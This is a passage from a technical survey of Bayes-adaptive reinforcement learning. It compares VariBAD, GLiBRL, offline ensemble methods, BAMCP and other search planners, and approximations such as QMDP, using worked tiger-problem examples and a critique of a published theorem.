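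The returns could also train the encoder, but Zintgraf and colleagues found this usually unnecessary, and leaving it out makes training much faster. Without this signal, however, the encoder learns to keep whatever helps prediction, even if other information would matter more for reward. In the tiger problem, encoding a rare sequence of hints incorrectly might barely affect the prediction score, but it could lead the agent to go through the wrong door and receive a reward of −500.

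The first VariBAD experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent gets +1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere, and returns to the start after 15 steps. Training covers four such episodes, or 60 steps, although the paper gives 45. VariBAD's behaviour closely matched the Bayes-optimal policy. The decoder's predictions also show the agent's belief. The predicted chance of a reward drops to zero in cells the agent has visited, and the spread of the belief falls almost to zero once the agent finds the goal.

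Zintgraf and colleagues then tested the methods on simulated walking robots, with five training runs per method. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and RL² learned less stably than VariBAD and did worse on one of the four tasks. PEARL, which acts on one sampled guess about the task at a time, took until the third episode to adapt. Two of the tasks have only two versions, running forwards or backwards, and the agent should be able to tell which it faces from the first few rewards. These two tasks test fast adaptation but require little planning of what to learn.

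### Is a partly Bayesian agent good enough?

Fellows and colleagues object that VariBAD is Bayesian only about *m*. It uses a single estimate of the decoder's weights, so they conclude that its policy would not be Bayes-optimal even if every approximation were perfect.

This conclusion is too strong when applied to the policy. VariBAD trains its policy on returns from the sampled environments, and the decoder doesn't affect those returns. A bad decoder harms the policy only if it leads the encoder to give the same output for histories that call for different actions. Otherwise, the policy can learn the right action for each history.

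The encoder's distribution does not have to be the correct posterior. Suppose a run of the tiger problem has exactly two hints, *m* can only be "left" or "right", and the decoder knows the true hint probabilities. After one hint for the left, VariBAD's objective is highest when the belief in "left" is 0.93, while the correct posterior is 0.85. The two differ because the objective averages the log probabilities of the possible second hints, which Bayes' rule does not count until the agent hears one. A policy trained on returns can still learn to listen again whenever the encoder outputs 0.93.

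The objection is stronger when there are few training environments. With an unlimited supply, the agent can learn what all environments have in common as precisely as it needs to. But a network trained on only ten may learn facts that happen to be true of those ten, and neither VariBAD nor RL² can represent uncertainty about how typical those environments are.

The main drawback of these methods, and the one Fellows and colleagues object to, is that they need to sample environments from the prior. For a robot in a factory, someone has to write a simulator that covers every kind of factory the robot might enter, and that simulator alone determines which environments the agent treats as possible.

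### Exact updates in GLiBRL

You and Kurniawati replace VariBAD's encoder with an exact calculation. Their method, GLiBRL, uses neural networks to turn each state and action into a list of features and assumes that rewards and next states are weighted sums of these features plus normal noise. Only the weights and the amount of noise differ between environments. With a suitable prior, Bayes' rule then has an exact formula. For the reward weights, it is

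$$M'=\Xi'^{-1}\big(C^{\top}r+\Xi M\big),\qquad \Xi'=C^{\top}C+\Xi,$$

where *C* holds the features of the observed steps, *r* the rewards, *M* the prior mean and Ξ the prior precision. Suppose there is one feature, always equal to 1, with a prior mean of 0 and a precision of 1. After a single reward of 3, the mean is 3/2 = 1.5 and the precision is 2. After three rewards of 2, the mean is 6/4 = 1.5 again, but the precision is 4.

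The order of the observations does not affect the result, which makes it easier to train from stored experience. However, the policy receives only the posterior means, so its input would be the same in these two cases, although the agent has more reason to explore in the first. GLiBRL also rescales the means to a roughly fixed length, which in this example would leave little more than their sign.

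You and Kurniawati report that also giving the policy the covariances made training very unstable, and that the rescaled means had the best success rate of the four representations they compared. So although GLiBRL's inference is more exact than VariBAD's, its policy is further from having the full belief that a Bayes-optimal agent needs. Its features are also single estimates, so Fellows and colleagues' objection applies to GLiBRL too.

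On three simulated walking-robot tasks, GLiBRL matched or beat RL², VariBAD and a Transformer agent by up to a factor of 1.5, using 1 million steps while they used 10 million. Part of this advantage probably comes from soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience, whereas the other three used PPO. PEARL is a fairer comparison because it also used soft actor-critic and 1 million steps, and GLiBRL beat it by up to a factor of 1.8.

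They also used MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or closing a door. In its ML10 and ML45 versions, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on five new ones. The table shows the average rank over the course of training for five of the seven methods they ranked, where lower is better. MAML is the only one of the five without memory of the current task. It learns initial weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a task. For AMAGO, the paper cites the 2024 successor, AMAGO-2.

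| Method | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| MAML | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| RL² | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| AMAGO | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | 3.94 | 3.83 |

GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on both versions. MAML's ranks are about as good, although its training does not directly account for the need to explore, and RL² ranks ahead of VariBAD, which has the more elaborate belief. Success on these tasks may therefore depend mostly on learning useful arm movements. The test tasks also differ in kind from the training tasks, so even a policy that was exactly Bayes-optimal for the training distribution might not do well on them. You and Kurniawati ran GLiBRL, MAML, RL² and VariBAD themselves, and took AMAGO's results from another paper.

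### The sampling distribution becomes the prior

Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line of memory-based agents from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which they present as an example of a large-scale generalist agent. AdA's training adds distillation, in which one network learns to copy another, and an automated curriculum, which selects the training tasks.

A curriculum can make learning faster, but it also changes the prior. If it put the tiger on the left in 97 of every 100 practice runs, the agent would learn to open the right door without listening. It would have solved the Bayesian Bellman equation for the curriculum's distribution instead of the intended prior. To get a policy that is Bayes-optimal for the intended prior, the designer has to return to that prior before training ends or correct for the difference.

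Zintgraf and colleagues describe two problems that may arise when an agent like VariBAD meets environments from outside its training distribution. The encoder's belief will be wrong, and the policy may respond poorly to beliefs that did not occur in training. An exact Bayesian agent with the wrong prior would have only the first problem, because it could still calculate the best action for any belief.

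### Sampling from a posterior fitted to fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the designer has no simulator, only a dataset of past behaviour. The data are usually consistent with several environments, so the designer can fit a posterior over them, draw an environment from it for each practice run, and train an agent with memory as before. The agent continues to learn when it acts in the real environment.

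Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) prove in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that a policy without memory can fall far short of the best adaptive policy. In their example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and a picture indicates the only one that is unlocked. If the agent misreads the picture and has no memory, it tries the same locked door forever, because neither its state nor its policy changes. An agent with memory tries another door. Most offline methods are pessimistic, meaning that they avoid actions with little data, but this does not help here.

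Their algorithm, APE-V, avoids a model of the environment. It trains several Q-functions, each standing for one possible environment, and a belief *b* that gives each a weight. Both the Q-functions and the policy take *b* as an input, so they can account for how the belief will change:

$$Q_k(s,b,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_k(s',b',a')\big].$$

To update its belief, the agent needs the probability of each observed transition in each environment, which it does not have. APE-V therefore multiplies the weight of each Q-function by exp(−δ²), where δ is its temporal-difference error. This makes the strength of the evidence depend on the units of reward. If two Q-functions start with equal weights and have errors of 1 and 2, the first gets 95% of the weight. If every reward is a tenth as large, the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, and the first gets 51%, although the agent has observed the same events.

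After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes, and a pessimistic version solved 75%. After training on 200 mazes, they solved 31% and 23%. D4RL is a standard offline benchmark that includes simulated walking robots, and a score of 100 on it roughly corresponds to an expert. APE-V scored 90.3 on one D4RL dataset and 98.5 on another, while its pessimistic counterpart scored 87.9 and 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues call the gains on D4RL relatively minor and suggest that its datasets rarely leave an agent with clearly different hypotheses to test.

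### Long imagined runs without pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) follows the sampling recipe more directly. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, fits 100 neural networks to the data, each a model of the whole environment, and treats them as equally likely draws from the posterior. It uses a single model throughout each imagined run. A recurrent Q-network learns from bootstrapped targets, and a recurrent policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values.

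The first example is a bandit where the data cover only one arm, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a pessimistic agent always plays the arm in the data. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the other arm and keeps playing it if it is better, so it loses a little reward when the new arm is worse and gains much more when it is good.

Without pessimism, an agent can easily overestimate actions that are missing from the data, and bootstrapping passes these errors on to other values. Ni and colleagues reduce the problem with long imagined runs. After *H* imagined steps, the target is

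$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^{H}Q(h_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

If the last Q-value is too high by 100 and γ is 0.99, the error raises the target by 95 after a run of 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 8 after 256. But a longer run gives the model more time to drift from reality, so NEUBAY stops a run when the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

Stopping earlier severely hurt performance on most tasks. The table shows average scores when the run instead ends at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, and for an agent without memory. It includes only tasks with a score above zero for Adroit (tasks for a robotic hand) and AntMaze (a four-legged robot navigating a maze).

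| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Runs end earlier | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 22.5 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking robots (9) | 64.7 | 16.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 1.9 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 32.7 | 1.3 |

Memory made little difference for the walking robots, so good scores there are not evidence that an agent adapts as a Bayes-optimal one would. In AntMaze, the agent without memory failed almost completely, as one would expect if the agent has to work out which model it is in. However, memory may also make training easier for other reasons.

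NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. The best pessimistic method beat NEUBAY on both benchmarks, scoring 83.6 on the first and 73.3 on the second. Across the six AntMaze datasets, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competitor that also learns a model. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment, which a designer with only a dataset could not do. This is common in offline research, and many of the competing methods use it too.

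Long memory was also hard to train. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, over which a tiny change in the recurrent weights can build up into a large change in the network's memory. For some datasets, the recurrent layers needed a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times smaller than that of the other layers.

The rule for stopping imagined runs also limits what the agent can learn about exploration. In the bandit example, the models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the untried arm as for the familiar one. NEUBAY's rule, which the bandit demonstration did not use, would therefore end a run as soon as the agent tried the new arm, and the agent would never practise what to do after seeing the result. In the full algorithm, the Q-network has to estimate the value of exploring far outside the data by extrapolating to histories on which it never trained.

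### When a posterior is weighted toward bad news

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) also uses an ensemble of models but reintroduces pessimism. For each state and action, the method selects the *k* models that predict the lowest future value and weights model *i* in proportion to exp(−*q*ᵢ/λ), where *q*ᵢ is its predicted value. If two models predict values of 30 and 20, equal weights would give an average of 25. With λ = 10, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the average is 22.7.

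Lin and colleagues call these weights a posterior belief and argue that they follow Bayesian principles because the values depend on the data. But Bayes' rule gives a model more weight when it predicted the data well, while this method gives it more weight when it predicts low rewards. Their Q-function also takes only the current state and action, so the agent cannot learn from its recent experience which model is right. They report state-of-the-art results on D4RL and other benchmarks, using the same settings on all of them. If those results hold up, they support careful pessimism but provide little evidence about Bayes-adaptive behaviour.

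Experiments by Ni and colleagues suggest why pessimism can help. Adding a small penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY left the average score on the D4RL walking robots almost unchanged, at 80.4, and a large one reduced it to 57.4. But on one dataset from a one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. If the 100 models were draws from the correct posterior, a penalty could not improve the average return over that posterior, though it might improve the return in a single environment. A likely explanation is that the models share some errors, which the agent learns to exploit. However much it remembers, the agent cannot discover that the true environment is missing from the ensemble.

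## Planning by search through future beliefs

A network trained on sampled environments does its planning in advance, so it has to handle every history it might encounter. An agent that can update its belief and simulate its environment can instead plan when it has to act, and then it only needs to consider beliefs reachable from its current one.

### BEETLE and the growth of polynomials

BEETLE, an algorithm that Poupart and colleagues published in 2006, still plans in advance, but its method is exact enough to show that a planner over beliefs has to store polynomials. Suppose running the machine fast breaks it with an unknown probability θ. Running it fast once, repairing it if it breaks, and running it slowly from then on is worth 38 − 7.2θ. If the plan also runs the machine fast a second time when it survives the first, the whole plan is worth 40.4 − 15.36θ + 5.76θ². Every further step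 multiplies the values of later outcomes by θ or 1 − θ, so the value of any finite plan is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities.

The agent values a plan under a belief by averaging the plan's polynomial over that belief. If all values of θ are equally likely, θ averages 1/2 and θ² averages 1/3, so the two plans are worth 34.4 and 34.6. The optimal value at any belief is the highest such average over all plans.

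The difficulty is that the number of plans grows rapidly with their length. A plan consists of an action and a further plan for each possible next state. With two actions and five next states, there are 2 plans of one step, 2 × 2⁵ = 64 of two steps and 2 × 64⁵, or about 2.1 billion, of three. BEETLE keeps only the best polynomial for each belief in a sample, and replaces long polynomials with combinations of a fixed set of simpler functions. Ma and Lee cite this work as an example of full Bayesian planning.

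### Sparse sampling

Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999 for known MDPs, replaces the full set of next states with a few random ones. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* applies it to beliefs. For each action, the planner draws *N* next states from its averaged forecast, updates the belief for each one, and repeats from there. It stops at a fixed depth *D* and uses an estimate of the remaining value. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and taking the best action at each belief.

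The amount of computation grows as (|*A*|*N*)^*D*, where |*A*| is the number of actions, *N* is the number of samples per action and *D* is the search depth. It does not depend on the number of states. With 3 actions, 10 samples and a depth of 6, the planner has to evaluate 729 million beliefs at the deepest level alone.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) reduces the branching by choosing among whole policies instead of single actions. The planner draws a few environments from the posterior, finds the best policy for each, and simulates each policy for *K* steps before branching again. With 4 actions, 2 samples and 200 steps, ordinary sparse sampling would need about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ simulator calls. With two policies and *K* = 100, this planner needs on the order of 16, although each call covers 100 steps.

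This saving leads to worse decisions in problems like the tiger problem. In either of its two environments, the best policy opens the safe door at once, so listening never appears among the candidate policies. The planner would have to open a door at the start, which has a value of at most −155. The error bound that Grover and colleagues prove also contains terms that sampling more policies does not remove.

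### BAMCP, one environment per simulation

Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP) keeps single actions but spends its effort unevenly, on the branches that look promising. Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced it in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* and published a longer account in 2013, *Scalable and Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Based on Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The planner builds a tree of possible future histories by repeating these steps:

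1. It draws one environment from the agent's current posterior.
2. Starting from the current history, it chooses the action with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*). Here *Q* is the action's average return so far, *n* is how often the planner has tried it at this history, *N* is the number of visits to the history and *c* is a constant. Untried actions go first.
3. It draws the next state from the environment chosen in step 1, and continues down the tree.
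4. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds it and finishes the simulation with a simple rule, the rollout policy.
5. It includes the resulting return in the average of every action it took inside the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens, updates its posterior and starts again.

In three hypothetical simulations of the tiger problem, the rollout policy listens once, opens the door that the hint favours, and then keeps taking the gold.

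| Simulation | Tiger drawn | First action | What follows | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Listen | A hint for the left, then gold behind the right door | 89 |
| 2 | Right | Open the left door | Gold from the first step | 100 |
| 3 | Right | Open the right door | The tiger, then gold | −410 |

If the search stopped here, the agent would open the left door. The fourth simulation tries that door again, and if it draws "tiger left", the average drops to −155, which happens to be the exact value.

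The planner never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, because grouping the simulations by history already conditions on that history, as it does in training on sampled environments. The planner must therefore choose its actions without using any information about the sampled environment beyond the history.

Guez, Heess and colleagues, in *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation* (2014), give a short proof that this works in general. For a given sequence of actions, the probability of the next states is the same whether the planner updates the belief at every step or draws φ once:

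$$\prod_{i}\sum_\phi P(\phi\mid h_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,\phi)=\sum_\phi P(\phi\mid h_t)\prod_{i}P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,\phi)$$

Here *h*ₜ is the history at which the search starts. For two hints that both point left, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.745 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.7225 + 0.5 × 0.0225. Both equal 0.3725. A planner that used the averaged environment throughout would get 0.25, because it would treat the hints as independent.

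The 2012 paper proves that the estimated value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a chosen numerical precision, if *c* is large enough. If *c* is too small, one unlucky simulation can keep the planner from retrying the best action. Suppose the agent has heard two hints that the tiger is on the left, so it should open the right door, but the first simulation to open that door draws "tiger right". This has a 3 in 100 chance and gives the door an average of −410. With *c* set to 3, as in the experiments, the planner would not try the door again until it had run about *e*^27,000 simulations. The constant has to match the scale of the returns, which is in the hundreds in the tiger problem.

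Even with a suitable constant, close decisions need many simulations, although a mistake in one reduces the expected return only slightly. At a lead of two, opening is worth 84.6 and listening 82.3, but the return from opening has a standard deviation of 87, so reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 7,600 simulated openings. Guez, Silver and Dayan saw the same slow convergence when they compared BAMCP with the Gittins index on bandits whose two arms were almost equally good.

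Drawing a complete environment for each simulation would be slow, so BAMCP draws only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs. This made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. It also let BAMCP plan in an infinite grid, where each cell holds a reward with a probability equal to a row parameter times a column parameter. The posterior for that grid has no exact formula. BAMCP has to approximate it only at the root, whereas sparse sampling would have to approximate it at every belief in its tree.

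### Sharing values between beliefs

BAMCP learns nothing about one history from simulations of another, even when both lead to the same belief. Guez, Heess and colleagues therefore replace the tree with a function that the planner fits during the search. They draw *M* environments from the posterior and give each a weight, which they multiply by the probability of every simulated transition in that environment. The list of weights *z*(*h*) then summarises the history, and the Q-function is

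$$Q(h,s,a)=z(h)^{\top}\,W\,f(s,a),$$

where *f* describes the state and action and *W* is a matrix of learned numbers.

In the tiger problem, two draws with the tiger on different sides are enough to represent the belief. After one hint for the left, the weights are 0.85 and 0.15, and the value of opening the right door is exactly 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 410 = 23.5. The value of listening is not a linear function of the weights. It is 61.9 when neither side leads in hints and 82.3 when either side leads by two, while a linear function that treats the sides alike must be constant. Any constant between 23.5 and 84.6 still produces the right decisions. However, if both draws have the tiger on the same side, which happens half the time with two draws from the prior, the weights stay the same whatever the hints.

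The method needed far fewer simulations than BAMCP to make good decisions in a two-armed bandit. It also works directly with continuous states, whereas BAMCP has to round them first. In a pendulum swing-up task with unknown dynamics, most runs of both planners succeeded within 8.5 seconds of experience, but simpler exploration methods did nearly as well.

Guez and colleagues suspected that this task required little planning of what to learn, so they made a harder version. The reward for balancing the pendulum was now equally likely to be +1 or −1 per step, and the agent could find out which only by reaching certain positions. The new method balanced the pendulum in more than 80% of runs, and BAMCP did so in about 35%. Posterior sampling almost always failed, as did the new method without its history weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that planning over future beliefs helps, although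 the researchers designed the task to require such planning.

### How the planners compare

The evidence is less consistent on the standard benchmarks. The table gives total rewards from the 2012 paper and from Grover and colleagues, who reran BAMCP with the original code.

| | Double loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP, 2012 paper | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
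| BAMCP, Grover and colleagues | 309.3 | 73.9 | 37.1 | 738.2 |
| Deep, sparse sampling | 380.6 | 79.0 | 50.9 | 945.0 |
| Seconds per run, BAMCP | 1.3 | 172 | 316 | 1,789 |
| Seconds per run, deep, sparse sampling | 1.7 | 5.7 | 142 | 1,532 |

Grover and colleagues' planner beats BAMCP's 2012 scores only on the two grids, although they conclude that it beats BAMCP everywhere. They chose each planner's settings from ten trial runs, which gave BAMCP only 100 simulations per step on the double loop. BAMCP improved steadily with planning time in the 2012 paper, but Grover and colleagues saw it get worse when they increased the simulations from 100,000 to a million.

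A more basic flaw in these benchmarks is that each one tests the agent in a single fixed environment, while a Bayes-optimal policy is only guaranteed to perform best on average over the prior. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by drawing a new environment for every run, from three families that resemble a five-state chain, the double loop and a 5 × 5 grid. The agents were given the distribution the environments came from as their prior in one set of tests, and a uniform prior in another.

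OPPS-DS, the strongest method overall, chooses a formula for scoring actions in advance instead of searching at decision time. It considers up to 7,407 short formulas, tries them on environments drawn from the prior, and keeps the one with the highest average return. It performed poorly with a few seconds of preparation but improved quickly once it had at least a minute. It was among the best methods on all three families with the correct prior, and with the uniform prior it was the best on two and tied for first on the chain.

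Among methods that need no preparation, the ranking depended on the time available for each decision. SBOSS, which merges several sampled environments into one optimistic model, needed the least time to beat random actions. With somewhat more time, Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus did as well as OPPS-DS when the prior was correct. The search methods, BAMCP and BFS3, needed the most time. BAMCP matched the best methods only on the double loop, and BFS3, a version of sparse sampling that tracks upper and lower bounds on values, did so only on the chain. On the grid with a uniform prior, an agent that planned in its estimated MDP and sometimes acted at random beat both.

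Castronovo and colleagues point out that they compared implementations, which matters most for small problems like these. They tested BAMCP with up to 25,000 nodes per decision, and the chain and the grid may need more. These families may also offer little reward for planning what to learn, as with the ordinary pendulum. Without the Bayes-optimal value for comparison, the results fit either explanation.

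### VariBASeD: search with a learned belief

BAMCP assumes the designer can write down a prior and sample from the posterior. VariBASeD, which de Vries and colleagues published in February 2026, learns the components that search needs. Like VariBAD, it trains an encoder that represents the belief and a decoder that predicts states and rewards. It also learns a policy and value function that take this belief as input.

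The search follows a population of simulated futures, called particles. Each particle picks an action from the learned policy, draws a reward and next state from the learned model, and updates its belief with the encoder. This update is a single step of a neural network, so unlike BAMCP the planner can afford one at every simulated step. The planner then multiplies the particle's weight by approximately

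$$\exp\big(r+V(\text{next})-V(\text{current})\big)$$

and redraws the population in proportion to the weights. If two particles start at a value of 1 and move to 1.5 and 0.5 without any reward, the first gets 73% of the new population. The first actions of the surviving particles serve both as the agent's decision and as training examples for the policy.

De Vries and colleagues note that exponentiating noisy rewards would make the planner seek out noise, so they use average rewards. But the formula also exponentiates the value of a randomly drawn next state. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has a lead of two hints for one side, knows the exact values, and applies this rule with discounting. Particles that listen and get another hint for the same side, bringing the lead to three, receive about 6.6 times the weight of particles that open the door. If equal numbers of particles listen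 and open, about 85% of the total weight goes to listening, although opening is better. Transitions in the paper's tasks have no comparable randomness.

De Vries and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks, with 30 training runs per setting. In a gridworld, the agent has six episodes of ten steps to find a hidden goal and return to it. In the other, it has 20 attempts to find high values of an unknown wavy function.

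| Task | Search settings compared | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 8 particles for 1 step, 16 for 2 steps, 32 for 4 steps | Clearly better |
| Function optimisation | 8, 16 or 32 particles for 1 step | Slightly worse |

They suggest that a small population adds noise that keeps the agent exploring the function, while looking further ahead helps in the gridworld. Since they increased depth and population together in the gridworld, the results do not show which helped. The learning curves levelled off early and then declined slightly.

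RL², the only competing method, learned nothing on either task. De Vries and colleagues say this may be due to poor tuning, so it is unclear how much search adds to a well-trained policy. Zintgraf and colleagues came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour on a very similar grid without search.

### Search with models fitted to a fixed dataset

The same kind of search can use models learned from a fixed dataset. The designer fits an ensemble of models, and the planner draws one at the root of each simulation. After each real step, the agent gives more weight to the models that predicted that step well.

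With continuous states, two simulations almost never reach the same next state, so the tree cannot group simulations by their observed histories. The planner has to group similar states, limit the number of branches, or use a value function that generalises between histories.

One extension of VariBAD, *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), plans with models learned from fixed data. De Vries and colleagues object that it does not update the posterior during planning. BAMCP does not do so explicitly either, but its actions can still depend on earlier observations in each simulation. A planner that neither updates the belief nor lets later actions depend on simulated observations assigns no value to gathering information.

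More search cannot correct errors that all the models share, which probably explains why an uncertainty penalty helped Ni and colleagues' agent on one dataset. A planner with more time is even more likely to find and head for a region where every model overestimates the reward.

### Values at the edge of the search

At every decision, a search needs a posterior to sample from, a simulator for each sampled environment and time to run it. A Q-network needs simulations only during training, if at all, and then chooses each action with one forward pass. But a search can use a new prior without retraining, and its errors shrink with more computation as long as the model is right.

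A search can also use learned values to evaluate the beliefs where it stops. At a lead of two in the tiger problem, the agent should open the door. The table compares the estimated values of listening and opening for searches that consider every outcome.

| Value assumed where the search stops | 1 step: listen, open | 2 steps: listen, open | 3 steps: listen, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.0, −5.4 | 4.2, 3.6 | 10.8, 11.7 |
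| 100, as if the tiger's position were known | 89.0, 84.6 | 85.2, 84.6 | 83.7, 84.6 |
| Exact Bayes-optimal value | 82.3, 84.6 | 82.3, 84.6 | 82.3, 84.6 |

With exact values, searching one step ahead is enough. Under the other two assumptions, the agent listens unless it searches three steps ahead. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* suggests estimating the value by averaging the optimal values of sampled environments, which gives the value of 100.

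An error in the learned value at a single belief can make the search choose the wrong action. If the value is 20 too high at a lead of one and exact elsewhere, a one-step search computes a value of 85.4 for listening and wrongly keeps listening, while a two-step search makes the right decision.

Rollouts can give worse value estimates. In the BAMCP experiments, the rollout policy acted at random half the time and otherwise followed values learned from experience. In the tiger problem, such a policy would open the tiger's door on one step in six, even when the agent knew where the tiger was. Rollouts would then estimate the value of having found the gold at about −770 instead of 100, and the planner would need many more simulations to correct this.

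## Shortcuts that leave out future learning

Search is slow because it has to work out what the agent might believe later. Most practical methods avoid this work by making a simple assumption about later beliefs. The mean-model approximation assumes that the belief never changes, while QMDP assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step. Posterior sampling draws one environment from the belief and treats it as the true one. Many methods add a bonus for uncertainty to replace some of the exploration that these assumptions leave out.

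### Frozen beliefs and vanishing uncertainty

Let *b*(φ) be the agent's current probability for environment φ, and let *Q*\*_φ be the optimal Q-function for an agent that knows φ. The mean-model approximation solves an ordinary Bellman equation with *b* held fixed:

$$Q_{\text{mean}}(s,a)=\sum_\phi b(\phi)\,\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{mean}}(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a,\phi\big]$$

QMDP averages the solutions for the known environments instead:

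$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,s,a)=\sum_\phi b(\phi)\,Q^*_\phi(s,a)$$

A mean-model agent plans as if, when it chooses its next action, it will have observed the next state but not updated its belief about the environment, whereas a QMDP agent plans as if it will know the true environment by then. The QMDP agent's values are never lower than the Bayes-optimal ones, because it assumes it will get this information without having to explore. Fellows and colleagues call the mean-model approximation "myopic" and the QMDP approximation "QBRL".

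The table shows the values that each method assigns in the tiger problem to listening and to opening the favoured door.

| Lead | Mean-model: listen, open | QMDP: listen, open | Exact: listen, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10, −254 | 89, −155 | 61.9, −155 |
| 1 | −10, −75.5 | 89, 23.5 | 69.9, 23.5 |
| 2 | −10, −14.4 | 89, 84.6 | 82.3, 84.6 |
| 3 | 63.9, 72.1 | 89, 97.2 | 86.5, 97.2 |

Under both approximations, the agent waits for a lead of three before opening a door, although it should open at a lead of two. The approximations give the same result because each assumes that the value of the next step does not depend on the current action, so only the immediate rewards matter. If the favoured door is safe with probability *p*, opening it gives 510*p* − 500 on average, which beats the −1 for listening only when *p* is above 0.978.

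Waiting for a lead of three is worth 59.9, close to the optimal 61.9, but neither method listens in order to learn. The mean-model agent initially plans to listen forever, because losing 1 per step is better than risking the tiger. It eventually opens a door only because it replans after every hint. The QMDP agent expects to find out where the tiger is after one step, whatever it does, so it listens, which loses the least reward in the meantime.

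We can see this by adding a fourth action, waiting, which gives no reward and no hint. QMDP values waiting at 90 and listening at 89. The mean-model agent also prefers waiting, because its immediate reward is 0 and listening's is −1. Both agents therefore wait and hear no hint, so their beliefs never change and they wait forever, for a total reward of 0. The Bayes-optimal agent ignores the new action, because waiting only delays what it would do anyway.

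| Method | Tiger problem | Tiger problem with free waiting | Machine of unknown type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 61.9 | 61.9 | 35.3 |
| Mean-model, replanning each step | 59.9 | 0 | 35.0 |
| QMDP | 59.9 | 0 | 35.0 |
| Posterior sampling | −155 | −155 | 34.8 |

Posterior sampling does worst in all three columns. In the tiger problem, the agent draws "tiger left" or "tiger right" with equal probability and opens the other door at once. Listening is not the best action in either environment, so the agent never listens, however noisy or dangerous the problem is.

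The results in the last column are less bad. A posterior-sampling agent draws a type before each run, so at first it runs the machine fast about half the time and gradually learns which type it has. In the long run it averages 7.3 per step over the two types, while the mean-model and QMDP agents always run the machine slowly and get 7. With a discount factor of 0.8, this gain comes too late to make up for the early breakdowns, but posterior sampling would do better than the other two shortcuts if the discount factor were high enough.

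### Checking Theorem 3.5 and Corollary 3.6

Fellows and colleagues use the tiger problem to argue that existing model-free methods can be far from Bayes-optimal. They consider agents that have one policy for each possible environment and mix these policies in proportion to the posterior. The best such mixture always combines the optimal policies for the individual environments (Theorem 3.5).

At the start of the tiger problem, this mixture opens each door with probability 1/2, which has a value of −155 under the corrected door values from the exact solution. If the agent instead uses "always listen" as its policy for both environments, the mixture also always listens and has a value of −10. This second mixture belongs to the same class and has a much higher value, so the theorem is false. The proof of Corollary 3.6 uses always listening as its comparison but omits the fact that this policy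 belongs to the class.

The proof of Theorem 3.5 wrongly treats the average returns of two different agents as equal. The first agent is told which environment it is in and follows the matching policy, earning 100 on average. The second mixes the two policies and has to choose a door without being told the environment, earning −155 on average. The first agent opens the left door and finds gold with probability 1/2, while the second does so with probability 1/4.

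The theorem also treats QMDP and posterior sampling as one method. Fellows and colleagues define a QBRL agent as one that takes the action with the highest average Q-value, which is QMDP. In the tiger problem, that agent listens first, because listening has the highest average, and earns 59.9. Fellows and colleagues calculate the averages for the two doors but not for listening. The mixture that opens a door at random is posterior sampling.

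By Corollary 3.6, in some problems no optimal QBRL policy is Bayes-optimal. This is true however one reads the definition. QMDP listens at a lead of two, when it should open a door, and posterior sampling makes the opposite mistake by opening a door at the start.

No other mixture in the class can be Bayes-optimal either. Suppose the latest hint is for the left. A Bayes-optimal agent must listen with probability one if left leads by one hint, and open the right door with probability one if left leads by two. A mixture chooses an action with probability one only if both of its policies do. But each policy depends only on the latest hint, so its action probabilities are the same in both cases, and the mixture cannot meet both requirements.

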